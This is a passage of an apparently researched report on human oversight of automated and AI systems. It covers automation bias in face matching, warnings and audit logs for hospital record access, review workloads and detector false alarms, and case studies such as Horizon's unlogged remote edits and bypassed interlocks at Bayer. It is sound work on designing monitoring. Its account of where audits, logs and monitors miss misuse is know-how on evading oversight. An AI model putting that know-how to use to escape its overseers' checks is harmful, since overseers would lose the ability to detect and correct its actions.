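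Two further experiments, each with 36 students, compared pairs with the same students working alone. On the standard test, pairs got 93.89% right, while their better members had scored 90.56% alone. This difference was not significant, so most of the benefit may have come from adopting the better person's answer. On a harder test with photographs of male models, pairs scored 86.67% and their better members 80.56%, a significant improvement. In both experiments, the students had practised alone before working in pairs. However, pairs also did better than their members did alone afterwards, so practice is unlikely to explain the whole benefit.

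These students helped each other by talking, which independent checkers are supposed to avoid. Discussion can combine what two people have noticed and let the less confident one defer to the other, but it can also spread a confident person's mistake. Having checkers judge separately and then discuss any disagreement would keep some of the benefits of both independence and discussion. The record should include the answers each person gave before they talked.

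Suppose each of the two people who must confirm a match under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act confirms 80% of true matches and 20% of false ones. If their judgments are independent, both will confirm 64% of the true matches and only 4% of the false ones. Adding the second person greatly reduces wrongful identifications, but users such as the police also miss more of the people they are looking for.

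The algorithm's answer may influence both people at once. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked 376 paid volunteers to judge pairs of photographs on a seven-point scale, from certain that the people were different to certain that they were the same. Some volunteers saw only the photographs. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed came from either a computer or a human. Two versions of the survey gave each pair opposite labels, so the researchers could separate the effect of the label from the difficulty of the photographs. They excluded 33 volunteers who failed an easy test with celebrities.

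Howard and colleagues analysed the answers using signal detection theory, in which a viewer forms an impression of how similar two faces are and accepts a match if the impression exceeds an internal threshold. The labels changed the volunteers' threshold, which moved the ratings by a full step on the scale, but did not change how well they could distinguish true from false matches. A "same person" label therefore made people readier to accept both true and false matches.

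Labels from a human had the same effect as labels from a computer, although the volunteers said they trusted humans less to identify people. This is a good reason to hide both the algorithm's answer and the first officer's answer from the second officer. But people who verify matches usually know that the system has already found one, so every case comes with a "same person" label. In the example above, suppose this knowledge raises each person's acceptance of true matches from 80% to 90% and of false ones from 20% to 35%. The two people would then both confirm 81% of the true matches and 12% of the false ones. The second person would still help, but about three times as many false matches would get through as without this knowledge.

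The experiment exaggerates how unhelpful such labels are, because each photograph pair received the right label in one version and the wrong one in the other, whereas it often makes sense to trust an accurate algorithm. The volunteers were also not trained examiners, and they filled in a paper survey with no time limit and no effect on anyone's freedom. But instructions alone may not solve the problem. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* cites an earlier experiment in which participants followed an invented algorithm's labels even when the researchers told them not to.

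An algorithm has more influence on people when the task is difficult. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that the algorithm's influence was stronger when the faces wore masks. People also rely more on automation under time pressure, as the title of the other study states. Both conditions apply to operators who have to overrule an AI system in an emergency, since they have little time and the evidence is often unclear. Ideally, people would correct the algorithm's errors and accept its help with their own, but *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* describes the results of earlier experiments as far from that ideal.

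### A warning email to hospital staff

*Effectiveness of Email Warning on Reducing Hospital Employees’ Unauthorized Access* (Jiang, Culbertson and Bai, 2022) tested what happens when people learn that their misuse of a system has been noticed. From January to July 2018, monitoring software at a large American academic medical centre identified 444 employees who had opened patients' records without permission. The hospital emailed 219 of them the same night, telling them that the system had identified them as opening a record without a known work-related purpose and that unauthorised access violated privacy. The other 225 received no email.

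During the trial, 4 of the 219 warned employees (2%) opened a record without permission again. Of the 225 unwarned employees, 90 (40%) did so, committing 326 further violations between them. The paper's figure of 95% effectiveness for the email is the relative reduction from 40% to 2%.

The hospital could identify the employees in both groups from its access records. It delayed all punishment until the trial was over, then disciplined every offender it had identified. The unwarned employees were therefore just as likely to be punished, but no message had told them that anyone had noticed. In the formal model of accountability, the probability of detection can deter people only if they believe in it. A log that names every operator may do little to deter misuse if nobody tells them about it.

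The email combined several messages, so the trial can't isolate the effect of being identified. Some employees may not have realised they were breaking a rule, for example by looking up a relative at that relative's request. Others may have feared dismissal. A trial could separate these explanations by sending one group a general reminder of the rule and another a message that mentions the record they opened.

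The paper also has faults that make the result less certain. It calls the study a nonrandomised trial, but its methods section states that the hospital randomly selected the employees who received the email. A gap between 2% and 40% is far too large to be chance if the selection was random, but if the hospital chose whom to warn, the groups may have differed from the start. Of the 326 repeat violations, 313 involved the same patient as the employee's first one, which suggests a continuing interest in a particular person. A few more employees with sick relatives or divorcing spouses in the unwarned group could have widened the gap, though they could hardly account for all of it. The paper does not compare the two groups' jobs or reasons for access.

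One sentence about statistics describes a comparison of Medicaid costs between non-profit and for-profit hospitals, which has nothing to do with emails. It looks left over from a different paper, and it leaves the actual analysis poorly explained. One of the three authors, Nick Culbertson, worked for Protenus, which sells software for monitoring access to patient records and could benefit from a positive result. These problems don't make the counts false, but another hospital should repeat the trial with a clearly described random selection before anyone relies on the 95% figure.

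Even a reliable result would apply only partly to operators. The trial concerned people reading files they had no reason to read, and a message was enough to tell them to stop. It did not measure whether anyone switched to a colleague's account, which the software might have missed. In a control room with shared passwords, a warning could lead operators to switch accounts, so they should have personal accounts before warnings are introduced.

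### Accountability that people feel

Accountability may do less to prevent honest mistakes. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated aircraft with electronic displays, in scenarios where the automation created opportunities for omission and commission errors. The researchers placed additional demands on some pilots to account for their performance, but these had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it against other information more often and made fewer errors.

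The second finding comes from an analysis that the researchers did after seeing the results, and they did not experimentally vary how responsible the pilots felt. Careful pilots may simply be more likely both to check the automation and to say that they feel responsible. In Skitka's first experiment with students, those who thought that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring made more errors of both kinds. That is also a correlation, but it suggests that training should address this belief, since adding an operator's name to a log is not enough to create a sense of responsibility.

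Dowsett and Burton's experiment supports the same conclusion. Students who had to tell an experimenter their answers were no more accurate than students who worked in private. An audience may make people try harder, but trying harder does not help much if they can't tell two faces apart. The hospital employees, by contrast, only had to leave the records alone. Identification therefore probably deters deliberate misuse more than it prevents errors of perception.

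Mosier and colleagues also found that when pilots later described their decisions, they tended to "remember" cues that had not been present. An operator who gives a false account after an accident may therefore be sincere. A stored copy of the screen would protect an honest operator who remembers an alarm that never appeared.

### Whether fear of blame delays a justified action

The same measures that deter misuse might make operators hesitate when they ought to act. The email trial cannot show whether this happens, because it counted only improper accesses. If some warned employees had also become reluctant to open the file of a patient who urgently needed help, the trial would still have recorded them as successes, since they committed no further violations. Hospitals that repeat the trial should also measure how often and how quickly warned and unwarned staff open records for legitimate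 emergencies.

The way a system keeps records can make an operator more reluctant to intervene. If the Northfield operator suspends load shedding, the log records her name, her reason and the 6,000 homes that lost power elsewhere. If she does nothing, the controller disconnects the hospital, and the log may not mention her. An operator who mainly wants to avoid blame would then have a reason to leave the controller alone, even when she knows it is wrong. She could also reasonably expect more sympathy for trusting the software than for overruling it.

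The suspension started 54 seconds before the controller was due to disconnect the hospital, so an operator who spent another minute worrying about the review would have been too late. An organisation can reduce the imbalance between scrutiny of overrides and scrutiny of inaction by recording when it displayed a warning, who was on duty and whether anyone acknowledged it. The reviewer then judges serious cases in which nobody intervened by the same standard as overrides, considering what the operator could have known at the time.

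The first message after an override also needs different wording from the hospital's email. A notice that an action had no known work-related purpose suits someone who has looked up a neighbour's test results. The message to an operator who has properly used an emergency path should confirm that the system has recorded the action, name the reviewer and invite the operator to add facts while they are fresh. If it reads like an accusation, colleagues will hear about it and may wait longer before using the emergency path themselves.

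A simulator experiment could measure whether named review makes operators more careful and whether it delays their interventions. Researchers would randomly assign operators to three groups. They would tell the first that an independent reviewer will examine every override under the operator's name, and the second only that the system keeps logs. The third would be told the same as the first, and also that the reviewer will examine decisions not to intervene. Overriding the AI controller would prevent harm in some scenarios and cause it in others. The researchers would count unjustified overrides and missed justified ones, and record the seconds before each action. If the third group acts as carefully as the first but sooner, the delay comes from reviewing only decisions to override, and the organisation can correct it without removing names from the log.

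## What access logs show about emergency use

Operators should use an emergency path rarely enough that someone can review every use. Hospitals have the longest experience with such paths, and their access logs show how often staff use them. The logs discussed here come from patient record systems without AI and record people reading files that their normal permissions did not cover. They are good evidence of how exceptions spread and how hard they are to review, but provide little evidence about the effects of a command to equipment.

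### An exception for half the patients

Røstad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined logs from a Norwegian hospital record system that relied heavily on exceptions. They found that staff used these too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was impractical to audit for misuse because it was huge and many of the reasons recorded in it were predefined or uninformative.

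*Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal* (Hystad, 2014), a master's thesis on access control in Norwegian hospitals, describes a patient record system with two ways around the normal permissions. Emergency access was for real emergencies. "Actualisation" was for lawful, everyday access that no one had foreseen when setting the normal permissions, for example because a patient's diagnosis had changed and another department had become involved.

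Later summaries of the study give different numbers. According to Hystad, staff at eight hospitals in Central Norway used actualisation 54,096 times in one month (17% of all record accesses) and emergency access 67 times (0.07%). These figures can't all be right, because if 54,096 is 17% of the total, 67 is only 0.02%. In another summary, 43% of the 12,258 users made more than 295,000 actualisations in the month and opened the records of about 54% of 99,352 patients. 54,096 is 54% of 99,352 and 67 is 0.07% of it, so Hystad's two counts are probably of patients rather than uses.

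On either reading, emergency access was rare, and actualisation was more common. This doesn't show that there were few emergencies, because a doctor in a hurry could use actualisation instead.

Hystad also cites a project at Rikshospitalet in Oslo, where actualisation accounted for about 15% of all opened documents. A third of the most frequent users did not consciously choose a reason from the list. Of 17 frequent users interviewed, about half found the procedure irritating, and the others said that one gets used to it. The second answer is more worrying for a reviewer because it suggests the reflexive clicking that NIST warns about.

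### What changed in Norway

Norwegian hospitals later moved towards "decision-based access", which a national standard had called for since 2001. It ties permission to a decision about a patient's treatment. For example, if a surgeon decides that a patient should return for a check-up a year after an operation, that decision allows the doctor on duty to open the relevant records when the patient arrives, even if the doctor has never met the patient. If the software finds no such decision, an employee can still open the records by choosing a reason from a list, which is known as "green light" access. In an emergency, authorised staff can use "blue light" access and must type the reason themselves.

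By 2014, western Norway had made the change and the north and south-east were making it. Central Norway, where Røstad and Edsberg's logs came from, was still waiting for a new record system, so there is no before-and-after comparison of the same hospitals.

Sørlandet Hospital, in the south, switched in October 2012. Hystad obtained its log of exceptions for August and September 2013.

| Reason in the log | Uses in two months | Share |
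|---|---|---|
| Internal control or quality assurance | 10,031 | 29.9% |
| Request from the patient's clinician | 6,733 | 20.1% |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14.4% |
| Documents for authorities, legal bodies and insurers | 4,375 | 13.0% |
| Request from the patient | 3,091 | 9.2% |
| Emergency (blue light) | 180 | 0.5% |
| Other reasons | 4,323 | 12.9% |
| Total | 33,577 | 100% |

Most of this emergency use is office work. The hospital's 588 secretaries averaged 19.9 uses each, or about 11,700 together, which is more than a third of the total. Its 730 doctors accounted for about 5,400.

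Sørlandet had 6,576 users and about 2.6 exceptions per user per month, compared with about 24 in Central Norway in the earlier study. The difference is large, but the two systems may count exceptions differently. At Sørlandet, one green-light grant lasts a day by default, and the employee can extend it.

A second, less encouraging explanation for the lower figure is that Sørlandet gave staff wider normal permissions than it had originally wanted, after they complained that the exceptions were cumbersome. Some accesses that would have been logged as exceptions therefore became ordinary ones, without anyone reading fewer files. To interpret a fall in exceptions, an organisation should also track how many records a typical employee can open without one.

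### Eighty-three hours of review a day

Suppose staff use an exception 1,000 times a day, and a reviewer needs five minutes to read each reason and check whether the employee was involved in the patient's care. The reviews would take about 83 hours a day, which is full-time work for eleven people.

At the same speed, reviewing Sørlandet's 550 exceptions a day would take about 46 hours, and reviewing the 295,000 in Central Norway would have taken around 800 hours a day. But Sørlandet had only three blue-light uses a day, which one person could review in 15 minutes. The Norwegian code of conduct for information security in health care requires hospitals to follow up every emergency access as a nonconformity, which is feasible at three a day.

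The workload is therefore a good reason to keep a separate emergency path and to keep ordinary work out of it. Hospitals may introduce the same record software without blue-light access, and Oslo University Hospital decided to do so. Its real emergencies would then presumably be recorded in the green-light log, alongside entries for letters to insurers.

Hospitals mostly check random samples, the records of well-known people and the records of patients who ask. Sampling reduces the work but also weakens the deterrent. If reviewers look at 2% of 1,000 uses a day, they need 100 minutes a day, and an employee who looks up a neighbour once has a 98% chance of escaping review. *Access Control in Heterogenous Health Care Systems*, which simulated a large hospital, found a complete audit of such logs unfeasible and described checking even a few percent as a very large job. A duty to examine activity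 records, like the one in the American HIPAA rule, is hard to enforce unless someone specifies how many records to examine.

### Looking for one misuse in a thousand

Software can sort the log before a person reads it, but misuse is rare, and that limits how far anyone can trust an alarm. Take 100,000 uses of an exception, of which one in 1,000, or 100, is misuse. A detector with 95% sensitivity finds 95 of them. If it also has a 5% false alarm rate, it flags 4,995 of the 99,900 legitimate uses. The share of alarms that are right is:

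95 / (95 + 4,995) ≈ 0.019

So about 2% of the alarms point to misuse, although the detector sounds accurate. The next table shows what would improve this figure.

| Sensitivity | False alarm rate | Misuses found | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 95 | 4,995 | 1.9% |
| 100% | 5% | 100 | 4,995 | 2.0% |
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | 100 | 49% |

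Reducing false alarms helps far more than finding every misuse, which makes little difference. A buyer of misuse-detection software should therefore ask first for the false alarm rate and how the supplier measured it.

A detector can be worth having even if only 2% of its alarms are correct. At 1,000 uses a day, it raises about 51 alarms, which take a little over four hours to review, compared with 83 hours for all 1,000 uses. The danger is in how the hospital treats the employees flagged, since about 50 of the 51 did nothing wrong. An alarm with this accuracy justifies checking the record, and perhaps asking the employee a neutral question, but not disciplinary action.

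Oslo University Hospital ran a pilot, which ended in 2012, that used software to look for signs of snooping in record lookups. According to Hystad, the project described 17 patterns that might indicate snooping and tested eight of them. The software scored about 7.3 million lookups, 150 of which received an especially high score, and the hospital passed 29 to clinic managers. That is a manageable number, but Hystad does not report what the managers concluded, so the 29 can only be treated as suspected snooping.

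Hystad asks why the pilot found so few improper lookups. In one Norwegian survey, 17.6% of 395 health workers admitted reading a record without a professional reason at least once, and in another, 13.6% of 264 did. These figures may be more compatible with the pilot's than they appear, because the surveys count people over a long period and the pilot counted lookups. If 15% of 10,000 employees each snooped once in ten years, there would be about 150 cases a year among many millions of lookups. Some people probably snoop more often, which would raise that number, and the pilot may have missed cases because it left nine of its patterns untested.

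The number of cases the software missed is also unknown. To estimate it, the hospital would have to review a random sample of lookups with low scores. Even if it reviewed 1,000 and found no misuse, the true share could be as high as 0.3% at 95% confidence, or about 22,000 cases in 7.3 million lookups. Planting known cases in a test copy of the log would take less work, but it would measure sensitivity only to the kinds of snooping the testers think of.

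*Behavior analysis in the medical sector* (2018) also looked for possible misuse by analysing users' behaviour in the break-glass log of the Academic Medical Center, a large Dutch hospital. Unusual behaviour is an unreliable sign of misuse, however. A specialist in a rare disease may have good reasons to open files all over the hospital. A nurse who reads the file of one neighbour on her own ward may be misusing her access, but her behaviour does not look unusual.

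### Fewer exceptions and better reasons

The most effective remedy is probably to give people normal permission for work they do regularly. Røstad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concluded that permissions should follow the process of care, which changes quickly and is often unpredictable. It suggested taking information about that process from sources hospitals already have.

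Røstad and Edsberg used the informative reasons they found in the log as starting points for new requirements. Røstad recommended six new categories of reasons, including referrals, requests from relatives, and patients who are in the ward but not correctly registered there. Sørlandet's software later had equivalents for four of the six. A category makes the log easier to read, but the employee still has to use an exception.

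At Sørlandet, quality assurance, follow-up work and documents for outside bodies made up 57% of all exceptions. If the hospital gave suitable permissions to the people who do this work, the daily review would shrink from 46 hours to about 20. These permissions should be narrow, because letting all secretaries read every file would shorten the log just as much without protecting patients. For example, a secretary who answers insurers might be able to open a patient's file only while a registered request from the insurer is open.

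Getting employees to record better reasons for access is difficult. Choosing from a list is quick, but an employee can pick the first item whether or not it fits, so Sørlandet's 10,031 entries for quality assurance may not all have been for that purpose. Free text can be more informative, but only if people know what to write. Hystad put repeated rounds of questions to a panel of the hospital's users, who named both problems among their ten most important. They also wanted more reasons to choose from, and proposed a standard reason that would apply to every access, which would save time but make the field useless. The panel agreed only weakly on how to rank its answers, so the order of its complaints means little.

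A useful reason includes something a reviewer can check, such as a referral number or the name of the colleague who called. Røstad and Edsberg also called for more structured and fine-grained logging. The software can fill in much of this automatically, including the ward, the time and the documents opened, so that the employee enters only what it can't fill in.

Users at Sørlandet also proposed being able to choose which information they open. An exception there opened practically the same information as normal access. With a choice, a doctor whose colleague phones to ask about a patient's medicines could open only the medication list. That would protect the patient and make the request easier to review than one for the whole file.

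### Explaining an access from other records

Explanation-based auditing looks for legitimate accesses instead of suspicious ones. For each access, software searches the hospital's other data for a connection between the employee and the patient. If it finds one, it adds the connection to the log entry as an explanation, and people review the entries that have no explanation.

Suppose a radiographer opens a patient's file. The audit software finds that a doctor ordered an X-ray for the patient the day before and that the radiographer works in the department that received the order. A reviewer can read this explanation in one sentence and move on. If the patient has had no X-ray, no appointment and no stay on any ward the radiographer works for, the log entry stays unexplained. Decision-based access uses similar connections, such as a planned visit or a place on the operating list, to grant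 permission beforehand. The audit can use a wider range of connections, because one too weak to justify granting access automatically may still explain why someone opened a file.

Removing explained uses also makes a detector's alarms more reliable. In the example with 100,000 uses, suppose the software explains 90% of the legitimate ones and none of the misuses. That leaves 9,990 legitimate uses and 100 misuses. The same detector now finds 95 misuses and raises about 500 false alarms, so 16% of its alarms are correct, up from 2%.

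This assumes that misuse never has an explanation, which is too optimistic. The nurse who reads her neighbour's file may work on the ward treating the neighbour. If 20 of the 100 misuses have an innocent-looking connection, the review excludes them, and the detector finds only 76 of the remaining 80. A hospital should therefore keep sampling the explained uses and disregard explanations that employees can create for themselves. The Norwegian standard requires reports that can reveal whether someone opened a record by inventing a treatment decision.

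Missing data can make legitimate accesses look suspicious. If a patient is on the ward but not in its register, he has no recorded connection with any of the staff treating him. Emergencies produce many such gaps because registration comes after treatment. The software should wait a day or two before it treats an emergency access as unexplained.

The explanation for an operator action would have to come from measurements, such as a sensor reading confirming that the water was cloudy when the waterworks engineer raised the chlorine limit. A reviewer would still have to judge whether 3 milligrams was the right limit.

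### Patients as reviewers

Norwegian patients can check some of the log themselves. *How health data about you is shared*, a page on the national health website Helsenorge, explains that they can see who viewed their health data, when and why, about a week after the access. A patient can recognise a former husband's name, but most patients can't tell whether an unfamiliar name belongs to a laboratory doctor or to someone who was merely curious, and some are too ill to look. The check also works only if the log names the right person, which authentication should ensure according to *Fact sheet 14*, Norwegian guidance on access control.

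Knowing that others can read the log may also discourage legitimate access, which the email trial did not measure. Two surveys cited by Hystad suggest that it does. In the first, 5.1% of respondents said that they had at least once avoided reading information they should have read because the access would be traceable. In the second, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that the thought of the log had stopped them from reading something they professionally ought to have read, slightly more than the 13.6% who admitted snooping. These figures are self-reported, and the surveys didn't establish whether any patients were harmed.

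Training may reduce the problem. The users at Sørlandet said that granting themselves access made them feel that they were doing something illegal and were mistrusted and watched, although the hospital expected them to do it whenever they had a genuine need. Hystad attributes this to a lack of training. It would help to show staff on screen when the exception is appropriate and to tell them how reviewers use the log.

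### Overrides that do not open a file

Hospital staff also use the word "override" when a nurse takes a drug from an automated cabinet before a pharmacist has checked the order, or when a doctor dismisses a warning from prescribing software. These actions need separate statistics. The nurse removes a physical object, and any harm comes from the drug. The doctor is only disagreeing with the software and usually needs no special permission to dismiss the warning. Frequent use of an access exception suggests poor permissions, but doctors may dismiss most warnings because the warnings are poor, and frequent cabinet overrides might only mean that the pharmacy closes at night.

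A control room with an AI controller has similar categories. An operator may open a restricted customer list, suspend load shedding or dismiss a recommendation. If 390 of a month's 400 overrides are dismissed recommendations, a manager can learn very little from the total. The utility should count suspensions separately and compare them with the number of times the controller acted or was about to act. It should also count cases in which an operator could have intervened but did not, since a low number of overrides can result from either a good controller or a passive crew.

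If suspensions are rare, a control room can avoid the review workload that overwhelmed the hospitals. With 12 suspensions a year, it can spend a whole day on each. But reviewers can't learn much about the crew from 12 cases. Even if all 12 were justified, the true share of unjustified suspensions could be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. Utilities with similar controllers would learn more by pooling their reviewed cases, with the operators' names removed.

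## Case reports from courts, accident investigations and AI companies

Hospital logs show how often staff use an exception, but rarely the result of a particular use. Courts, accident investigators and AI companies have examined individual interventions in more detail, usually because something had gone wrong. None of the six cases below involves an operator who overrode a safety-critical AI system, but the table shows how closely each one resembles that situation.

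| Case | AI component | Safety-critical | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post Office Horizon, from 2000 | No | Arguably, since branches paid out pensions and benefits | Court judgment |
| Oldsmar water plant, 2021 | None reported | Yes | Officials' statements |
| Bayer CropScience, 2008 | No | Yes | Accident investigation |
| Grok's system prompt, 2025 | Yes | No | Company's statement |
| Amazon's Kiro agent, 2025 | Yes | No | Press report and company's reply |
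| OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026 | Yes | No | Company's report and outside investigation |

### Support staff who could change any branch account

Subpostmasters run branch post offices in the United Kingdom under contract to the Post Office. From 2000, they kept their accounts on Horizon, a system that the technology company Fujitsu operated. When a branch held less cash than Horizon calculated, the Post Office generally blamed the subpostmaster. *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025), a summary from the public Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, describes people who were held responsible for small alleged losses and others who were wrongly imprisoned.

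Subpostmasters who denied taking money needed to know whether anyone else could have changed their accounts. The High Court dealt with this question in *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), a case brought by Alan Bates and other current and former subpostmasters. The judge, Fraser (2019), found in *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* that Fujitsu staff could insert, edit or delete transaction data, install fixes that affected it, and rebuild it, all without the subpostmaster's knowledge or consent. Post Office staff could also insert transactions, but only while physically in the branch.

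Fujitsu staff needed some remote access to repair accounts that software faults had damaged, but the access Fujitsu gave them went far beyond repairs. The experts for both sides agreed that anyone with a role called APPSUP "could pretty much do whatever they wanted". Everyone in the support team that investigated difficult faults had this role for many years, although Fujitsu's internal documents recorded that they were not supposed to have it.

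Horizon's attribution failure was especially harmful because a transaction that Fujitsu inserted could look as if the subpostmaster had entered it. This was disputed until shortly before Fujitsu's witnesses testified, when they accepted the account of a former colleague, Mr Roll. Mr Godeseth, Fujitsu's chief architect for the Post Office, then confirmed it in court. When seven people share a password, as in the second Northfield story, an investigator at least knows that there are seven suspects, but Horizon's record could identify a single person who had done nothing and who was liable for the shortfall.

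### What the logs could prove about remote changes

Fujitsu kept separate logs of its privileged users, the staff with the most powerful permissions. These logs could have shown who had really made a change, but they contained very little.

| Period | Content of the privileged-user logs |
|---|---|
| Before 2009 | No logs |
| 2009 to July 2015 | Times when a user logged on and off |
| After July 2015 | Too little to be useful evidence of remote access, as both experts agreed |

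Mr Coyne, the subpostmasters' expert, established that staff used the APPSUP role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019. Dr Worden, the Post Office's expert, said this amounted to about one person using the role each working day. Fraser gave the same approximate rate for the whole life of the system, as far as records existed, but this is an extrapolation for the years before 2009.

Suppose a subpostmaster disputed a shortfall from a four-week accounting period in 2012. At that rate, the log would contain about 20 uses of APPSUP in those weeks, with the time of each but not the branch or the changes made. Horizon served many thousands of branches, so most shortfalls probably had other causes, but neither the subpostmaster nor the Post Office could prove whether any of the 20 uses had affected this account.

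Change records were a second source of evidence. Fujitsu was supposed to document remote alterations in them, but Fraser found the process piecemeal and ad hoc. Staff wrote a substantial share of the records after the event, and the person who requested a change often also had to monitor it. The auditors Ernst & Young had reported weaknesses in these controls in 2011, and Fujitsu did not correct them promptly.

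Horizon's audit store held better evidence for some disputes, but people rarely looked at it. It was the only source that showed which keys someone had pressed in a branch. The Post Office had to request this data from Fujitsu, which charged for it. Subpostmasters could see only their own transaction and event logs, which were available for 42 days and later for 60. Horizon had no button for disputing a figure. In the *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (2019), Fraser remarks that secure storage is not effectively used if people rarely or never consult it, particularly in a dispute.

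The inquiry has published a draft paper by Fujitsu (2025) whose file name suggests a date of March 2017. In it, Fujitsu accepted that "super users" could in theory alter Horizon's audit trails without authorisation, but argued that this would be very difficult and that discrepancies between logs would "almost certainly" reveal it. Such discrepancies would come to light only if there were a second log with enough detail and somebody compared the two. The privileged-user logs lacked enough detail for that comparison.

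### The £4,000 correction of 2010

The judgment also describes a remote change that came close to being a governed action. On 2 March 2010, a subpostmaster tried to move £4,000 from one stock unit, a part of the branch with its own cash and stock, to the main unit. The system crashed and issued two receipts with the same session number, and the first unit then showed a loss of £4,000.

Fujitsu's staff proposed correcting two lines with a special tool and noted that the Post Office would have to approve the correction. In their change record, they cited the branch's loss and a system fault as reasons, and scheduled the work for 16:00 on 10 March, with a duration of 30 minutes. The subpostmaster consented. A reviewer could therefore have established what Fujitsu intended to change, why and when.

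The incident record was less reliable about the cause. Fujitsu never fully explained the fault, and at one point someone changed the "defect cause" to a code for user error. Fraser found nothing to suggest that the subpostmaster had caused it. A manager who used the codes to count the causes of shortfalls could have treated this case as evidence against subpostmasters. A record of a correction therefore also needs an honest account of the fault that made it necessary.

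Staff also used the tool in ways its design did not allow. According to its design document, it could only insert balancing entries, not update or delete existing ones. The Post Office's solicitors stated that staff had used it 2,297 times, but that only one use, the £4,000 correction, had inserted a balancing entry. The others mostly unlocked stock units, which the solicitors said did not affect branch accounts. These uses relied on update commands, and Godeseth agreed that they went "way beyond" the design's intent. Even if all of them were harmless, they show that a limit in a design document is not enough unless the software enforces it.

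Fraser considered the tool of minor importance because staff with the more powerful roles could do far more without it. Similarly, the Northfield operator could avoid the emergency panel by going to the server.

### What has changed since the Horizon trial

Some of Fujitsu's rules were stricter by the time the trial began. A work instruction dated 20 February 2019, about three weeks earlier, allowed a separate operations team in Belfast to assign APPSUP temporarily, under approved change control, for unforeseen live amendments (Fujitsu, 2019). This resembles break-glass (emergency) access. Staff had to link each use of the correction tool to an incident and record it, but they didn't need approval. The instruction doesn't show how well staff followed these rules.

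Fraser found that the first version of Horizon, used until 2010, was "not remotely robust", that the robustness of the second was questionable, and that the version in use since February 2017 was far better. He accepted that 22 of the faults the experts listed had lasting effects on branch accounts. He also found that remote access had affected the reliability of some accounts, but poor records made it impossible to say how many. Faults often led to remote repairs, which could introduce further mistakes.

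Fujitsu had tried to keep the court from learning about its staff's powers until shortly before the trial, and may not have fully disclosed them to the Post Office either. As a result, the Post Office had made misleading public statements about them. Computer Weekly reported that Fraser had "very grave concerns" about the truthfulness of evidence Fujitsu employees had given in earlier court cases, and that he decided to send a dossier to the director of public prosecutions. A company that asks a court to rely on its logs should therefore also have to disclose who can change the data and the logs.

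The public inquiry has not finished its report. The first volume, published in July 2025, covers the human impact and compensation. The chair gave an update on the remaining parts on 8 July 2026 (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* (Post Office Scandal) described publication even in September 2026 as deeply unlikely, and reported that the police were waiting for the final report before recommending charges. The 2019 judgment is still the most detailed public finding on remote access.

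### Oldsmar: an intruder or an operator's mistake

On 5 February 2021, the setting for sodium hydroxide (lye) at the water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, rose from about 100 to 11,100 parts per million. Route Fifty's *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error* (2023) summarises the original account, in which an operator saw his mouse pointer move by itself and open the treatment controls. He lowered the setting immediately.

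Officials treated the incident as an attack. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office's *Detectives Investigate Computer Software Intrusion at Oldsmar’s Water Treatment Plant* (2021) called it an unlawful intrusion. Six days after the incident, The Washington Times (2021) reported on a federal advisory that blamed "unidentified cyber actors" and listed poor password security and an outdated operating system as likely reasons for the breach.

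Two years later, Oldsmar's former city manager told a conference that there had been no attack. Bay News 9's *Cyberattack on Oldsmar's water supply never happened, official says* (2023) quotes him as calling the incident a "non-event", probably caused by the same employee officials had praised for catching it. He said the FBI had reached the same conclusion after four months.

The FBI was more cautious, telling CyberScoop that it "was not able to confirm" that a targeted intrusion had started the Oldsmar incident. ABC Action News' *FBI and former city manager say Oldsmar cyberattack never happened* reports the same position, but its headline goes further than the FBI did. Investigators may find no trace of an intruder because there was none, or because the system kept too few records to show one.

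The evidence indicates that a setting was changed and quickly reversed, but it does not establish whether the command came from a stranger, a colleague at another computer or the operator's own mouse. An important reason for this uncertainty is that the plant used a shared password for remote access. The plant therefore lacked both authentication and attribution.

The permission was also too broad, since the system accepted a setting 111 times the normal one. A command that rejects dangerous values, as in Clark and Wilson's model, would have stopped both an attacker and a careless operator. The plant also had pH alarms, and according to ASCE's *Cyberattack on Florida water treatment facility should prompt security assessments* (2021), the city manager said at the time that they would have alerted staff soon enough to correct the change.

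Oldsmar then blocked further remote access, which was a sensible precaution against an intruder but would not prevent an operator from entering the same value at the plant. The dispute has also affected MITRE's public catalogue of attacks, where the entry *Oldsmar Treatment Plant Intrusion* still attributes the change to unidentified attackers but now carries a deprecation warning. Anyone who cites Oldsmar as an example of sabotage should mention that the cause is disputed.

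### Bayer CropScience: protections bypassed during a restart

An explosion at the Bayer CropScience plant in Institute, West Virginia, killed two workers and injured eight on 28 August 2008. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) published its report, *Pesticide Chemical Runaway Reaction Pressure Vessel Explosion*, in January 2011. Staff were restarting a pesticide unit when the contents of a pressure vessel began a runaway reaction, which produces heat faster than the equipment can remove it. The vessel burst and sprayed out solvent, which caught fire. About 40,000 nearby residents had to stay indoors, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Bayer Accused Of Skirting Safety*.

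The CSB found that during the restart, staff had bypassed some safety interlocks, which automatically block a step until conditions are safe. Nobody had reviewed and approved the unit's operating procedures beforehand, the operators lacked adequate training, and the control board was not properly set up for a recently upgraded control system. The press summary from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre describes the bypass as intentional and links it to a decision to speed up the restart.

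The bypass removed a protection so that production could resume, not to respond to an emergency, and a restart can usually wait for approval. The CSB's findings focus more on preparation than on who set the bypass. Investigators could establish that the interlocks were off, and a personal login would not have made the reaction safer.

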